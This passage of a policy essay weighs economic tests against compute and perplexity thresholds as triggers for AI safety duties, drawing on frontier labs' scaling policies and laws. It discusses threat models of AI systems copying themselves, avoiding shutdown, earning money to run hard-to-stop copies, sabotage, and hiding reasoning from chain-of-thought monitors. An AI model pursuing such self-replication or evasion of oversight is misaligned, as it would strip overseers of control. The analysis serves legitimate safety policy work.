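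This doesn't prove that the April result predicted the attacks, since criminals were using cheaper models to exploit familiar weaknesses. Measuring the harm directly was slow too. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the growing number of weaknesses companies were discovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC did not report the rise until three weeks later.

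A late sign can still be useful if the harm is slow. If AI replaces workers over 15 years, a government that notices in year three still has time to change taxes, benefits and training. It may be better off waiting for solid evidence, because early forecasts of job losses have often been wrong. For example, a government that had immediately retrained everyone whose job economists once considered vulnerable to offshoring would have wasted a lot of money. This argument is weaker if AI suddenly becomes able to do whole jobs, since the government might then have months instead of years.

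### How much warning would each danger give?

An economic test would give late warning, or none, of an AI that can avoid being shut down. Models could already copy themselves in simplified tests while AI-run businesses were still losing money. An agent that used stolen money or ran on other people's computers without permission would never trigger the test.

The test could give early warning of an AI that buys the means to do harm, if the AI has to earn the money first and the threshold is low. Suppose an AI's wealth doubles every month and it becomes dangerous at $10 million. A threshold of $10,000 would give about ten months' warning, while a threshold of $1 million would give a little over three. The test would give no warning if a rich owner supplied the money, or if the AI needed only $168 to break into a network.

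A test of shopkeeping or of jobs in general would probably give no warning that AI was about to accelerate AI research. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory before selling it to anyone, so the model could speed up research without customers, a reputation or a bank account. Even a test of an AI researcher's job might come too late if it required the AI to do the whole job as cheaply as a human, because the danger would already have arrived by the time an AI passed.

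Of the dangers AI might pose, economic tests are best suited to workers' loss of bargaining power. Passing Mann's test would be an early warning, because most employers would take much longer than the test's three months to replace their staff. Evidence of AI systems earning money in many occupations would come later but would be harder to dismiss. Profit from a single AI-run business is much weaker evidence that workers are losing bargaining power, since the business may still need people. One of the first things Luna did, for example, was hire staff.

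## Could a safety policy or a law use an economic test as its trigger?

Anthropic has already tried a threshold based on a job. From October 2024, its safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic replaced this threshold 16 months later. By then, the company was struggling to tell whether its models had reached it.

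### Anthropic's researcher threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that showed early signs of autonomous replication. In October 2024, Anthropic made these abilities a checkpoint instead, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in its change log that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Anthropic later decided that abilities at this level did not justify the stronger safeguards.

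A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. One danger that worried Anthropic was AI systems "generating their own revenue" and using it to run copies of themselves that are hard to shut down. Anthropic tested for this economic autonomy with programming tasks, which cost less and produce results sooner than having a model run a business.

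The researcher threshold required Anthropic to protect any model that reached it against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic also had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

To judge whether a model could do the job, Anthropic used short research tasks and, as models began to beat those, surveys of its staff. It did not try a model in the job for a few months. According to the reports it published with each model, none of 18 employees thought Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level role. None of 16 thought better tools could turn Claude Opus 4.6 into a replacement within three months, although the median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

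In February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

A survey of 16 people is weak evidence. Even if one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, 16 picked at random would all say no 19 percent of the time. The respondents also worked for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes, but they knew the job better than any outsider. Readers of Redwood Research's blog asked Anthropic for clearer estimates of how much AI speeds up its research, and one suggested that outsiders write the survey questions.

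*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releasing their models partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk, and that benchmarks can no longer supply this limit once models do well on them. Models would still fail a business test, but GPT-6.2 Astra failed in business and broke into a network in the same month, so a low business score is weak evidence of an upper limit on a model's hacking ability.

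### Replacing the whole research staff

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model can now cross the threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

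The first condition is much harder to meet than the old threshold, which an AI could have crossed by replacing junior researchers, even if it couldn't replace the people who choose the projects. The cost limit is sensible, though. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, a system that did their work for $4 billion would count, and a company in a race might well pay that.

The second condition is meant to measure the danger directly. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year makes training 9 times more effective, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times more effective. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the increase, and that progress will accelerate further.

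Anthropic has had to clarify this condition twice. In April 2026 it explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. In July it added that the condition does not apply if AI only offsets a slowdown with other causes. In the July change log, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

It makes sense to ask what caused a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began growing nearly twice as fast around April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the speed-up does not show that AI had taken over the research.

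In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This may not meet the second condition, because twice last year's rate is not necessarily twice the fastest rate without AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion as they could check a shop's audited accounts.

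Crossing the threshold also has weaker consequences than before. Anthropic will get an outside review of its risk report if it has redacted important parts of the public version. But it commits to delaying a model only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable worry, and a company that adopted Suleyman's test as a trigger would have it too.

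### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also compares AI with research staff. A model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". This level measures how much a model helps people, so a model could meet it without being able to do any job alone. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

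The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a capability level for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". An AI that cost four times as much as the team would therefore not meet Google's threshold, though it could meet Anthropic's.

| Company | What the AI must do | Cost limit | Replication |
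|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replace all researchers, or double the pace of progress | Five times the human cost | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: help like a mid-career engineer; Critical: automate AI research | None stated | A subject for research, without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Automate any team that improves AI | About the human cost | No separate threshold |

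Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closer to an economic test because it had a level for AI that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this level in 2025. All three companies have kept a threshold for one kind of job, AI research, but none has a threshold that requires an AI to make a profit.

### What the law counts

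Existing laws mostly use measures that are available before anyone tests the AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

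The revenue figure measures a company's earnings, including those from products unrelated to AI, rather than a model's economic ability. It is meant to spare small firms paperwork, so a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers escapes the heaviest duties.

Training compute is easy to count and a developer knows it in advance, but the same amount produces a more capable model as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's 2025 policy used an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take fewer than 5 × 10^24 in three years, below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

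No law in force seems to define advanced AI by what it can earn or how many jobs it can do. Some come close in other ways:

- **The EU's AI Act** lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its level of autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Success in an economic test could count as evidence of autonomy.
- **California's SB 53** includes in its definition of catastrophic risk a model that commits theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, if one incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage. This describes a harm, and a model could cause it without passing any test of honest business.
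- **A US Senate bill** that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 describes superintelligence partly as AI that works autonomously for long periods and matches people across most domains or tasks. Like OpenAI's Charter, this leaves someone to decide what "most" means.

### How would a regulator run a jobs test?

Suppose a law imposes extra safety duties on the developer of any AI that succeeds in at least half of its placements across 20 remote jobs. For each job, the regulator recruits ten employers who agree that some of their remote hires may be AI. Each employer takes on the AI for two months and then decides whether its work was as good as a competent person's.

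| Expense | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for employers | 200 placements × 2 months × $6,000 | $2.4 million |
| Computing | 200 placements × 60 days × $133 | $1.6 million |
| Supervisors | 20 people × 2 months × $15,000 | $0.6 million |
| | | **$4.6 million** |

The computing figure is what Bottleneck Labs' agents used per day, and the other figures are rough assumptions. The total is less than 1 percent of the revenue of any company above California's $500 million threshold, so the developer can afford to pay. It should pay the regulator, which then hires the testers, because testers who depend on a developer for their next contract may hesitate to report a result that costs it money.

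The test's length is a bigger problem than its cost. It would take about five months, including two to recruit employers and one to check the results, and the developer might have a better model by then. The regulator could ban the sale of each model until its test ended, but delaying every harmless model by five months would be expensive. If it allowed sales during the test, any warning would come after the model was already on sale.

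One compromise is to start with a few days of simulated work and require placements only for models that do well. A developer that wanted to sell such a model immediately could adopt the safeguards first, then remove them if the model clearly failed its placement.

A result just below the threshold is likely to be disputed. If an AI succeeds in 94 of 200 placements, or 47 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The developer will say that its model failed the test, but the true success rate could easily be above the 50 percent threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a good rule for this: if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under that rule, the developer would avoid the extra duties only if its model succeeded in about 86 placements or fewer. The margin should be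 wider still if results vary a lot between occupations, because the regulator can learn little about the other 19 occupations from ten placements in one.

The law could also phase in duties at several thresholds, so that less depends on one number. It might require the developer to report more to the regulator at success in 25 percent of placements, to strengthen protection against theft at 40 percent, and to meet the full duties at 50 percent. Developers would then have less reason to dispute the last few placements.

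A fixed test can also go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. A legislature is much slower than a company board, so it should put the duties and the burden of proof in the law and let the regulator revise the list of jobs, perhaps once a year.

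### Who pays when the AI cheats a customer?

A profit test needs fewer participants. The developer could provide $500,000 for five runs of Suleyman's test and would get back whatever money the businesses had left. But a six-month run would take about ten months to score, because customers need time to dispute payments. The test would also put at risk members of the public who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

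An injured customer can't sue the AI, and suing a regulator is hard in many countries. The law should therefore make the developer liable for any harm its AI does in the test, even if the developer was careful. It should also require insurance that lasts for several years, because an employer may not discover an AI bookkeeper's tax error, for example, until long after the test.

However, the regulator should be responsible for its own mistakes. An error in AISI's instructions contributed to the attacks on real organisations in July 2026, and it would be unfair to make a developer pay for harm that a tester's instructions had caused. The regulator also needs staff who can stop a run at once, because an AI could send thousands of false invoices while they waited for a court order.

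Under a profit test with a single pass mark, an AI that turns $100,000 into $950,000 would be treated very differently from one that reaches $1 million, even though it is hardly less capable. Here too, the law could impose the duties in steps.

### A speed limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold with almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave the first token that actually appeared a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, then for a text of n tokens:

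loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A better model has a lower loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

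The limit might become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models for which OpenAI published results, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Suleyman's proposal includes a number, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

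Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his three objections:

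1. **Loss can rank models in the wrong order.** GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
2. **Developers can game it.** They can change the training method so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
3. **It may encourage a riskier kind of training.** Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

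*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit was lifted, when progress might jump. They still think a limit would be better than none if a reasonable third party enforced it.

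Losses per token are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A regulator could largely solve this by calculating the loss per character on the same text.

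Perplexity has one clear advantage over profit, which is that it is more directly linked to a particular danger. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading what it writes would then see less of its reasoning. No one has shown a similar link between running a shop and escaping supervision.

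An economic test may also be a better basis for a law than training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers such a test to compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

| | Training compute | Perplexity | Economic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the result is available | Before training ends | Soon after the first stage of training | Months after the model is finished |
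| Cost of measuring | Very low | Low | Millions of dollars for a large jobs test |
| Effect of reinforcement learning | Counts the computing used, but not how well it worked | Missed | Included |
| Who can measure it | The developer, or an auditor with access | The developer, or an auditor with access | Anyone with access to the model |

An economic test would catch o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 if that advantage made o3 better at paid work. It would also include the effects of better tools and of many agents working together, which don't change the underlying model's perplexity. But Kaplan prefers to cover these gaps without requiring an AI to earn money, by measuring the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measures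 that don't require earnings: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide up their computing power.

### A trigger, one sign among several, or neither?

Supporters of an economic trigger can argue that people have to find a threshold convincing, because a government that wants to delay a valuable product will face lawsuits and angry investors. Few voters know what a loss of 0.69 means, but most would understand that an AI had done half of 20 jobs as well as a competent person. A real employer's verdict is also harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, and outsiders can repeat the test without seeing a company's secrets.

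This argument works best for duties that deal with job losses, such as paying into a retraining fund. It is much weaker for a pause or for protection against cyberattacks, because a model could be dangerous without passing the test, and public support for a pause would come too late if the evidence arrived after an attack.

If a regulator uses the test as one sign among several, the test doesn't have to catch every dangerous model. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that 30 percent of the dangerous models pass the test but only 5 percent of the harmless ones do. Six dangerous and four harmless models would pass. A pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to 60 percent, while a fail would lower it only to 16 percent. With numbers like these, a regulator should require more safeguards when a model passes but never remove any because it fails. The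 other thresholds would still apply to models that did badly in business.

The real numbers are unknown, and the test would be useless if dangerous and harmless models passed equally often. A regulator could start by requiring developers to report economic results, with no further duties attached, and compare the results with incidents over several years.

The best argument for giving economic tests no role is that a test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. By November 2026, AISI's results were already a good reason to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra's use for hacking. Whether the model could run a profitable shop would not have changed the need for those restrictions. The $4.6 million for a jobs test could instead pay for more tests of hacking or replication, which would put no customers at risk. A failing result might even do harm if politicians took it as proof that the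 model was safe.

That is a strong objection to using economic tests to decide on cybersecurity or weapons safeguards, for which more direct tests exist. It is less convincing for a labour ministry, because exposure scores don't measure whether an AI can hold a job, and a ministry that waited for layoffs would find out too late.
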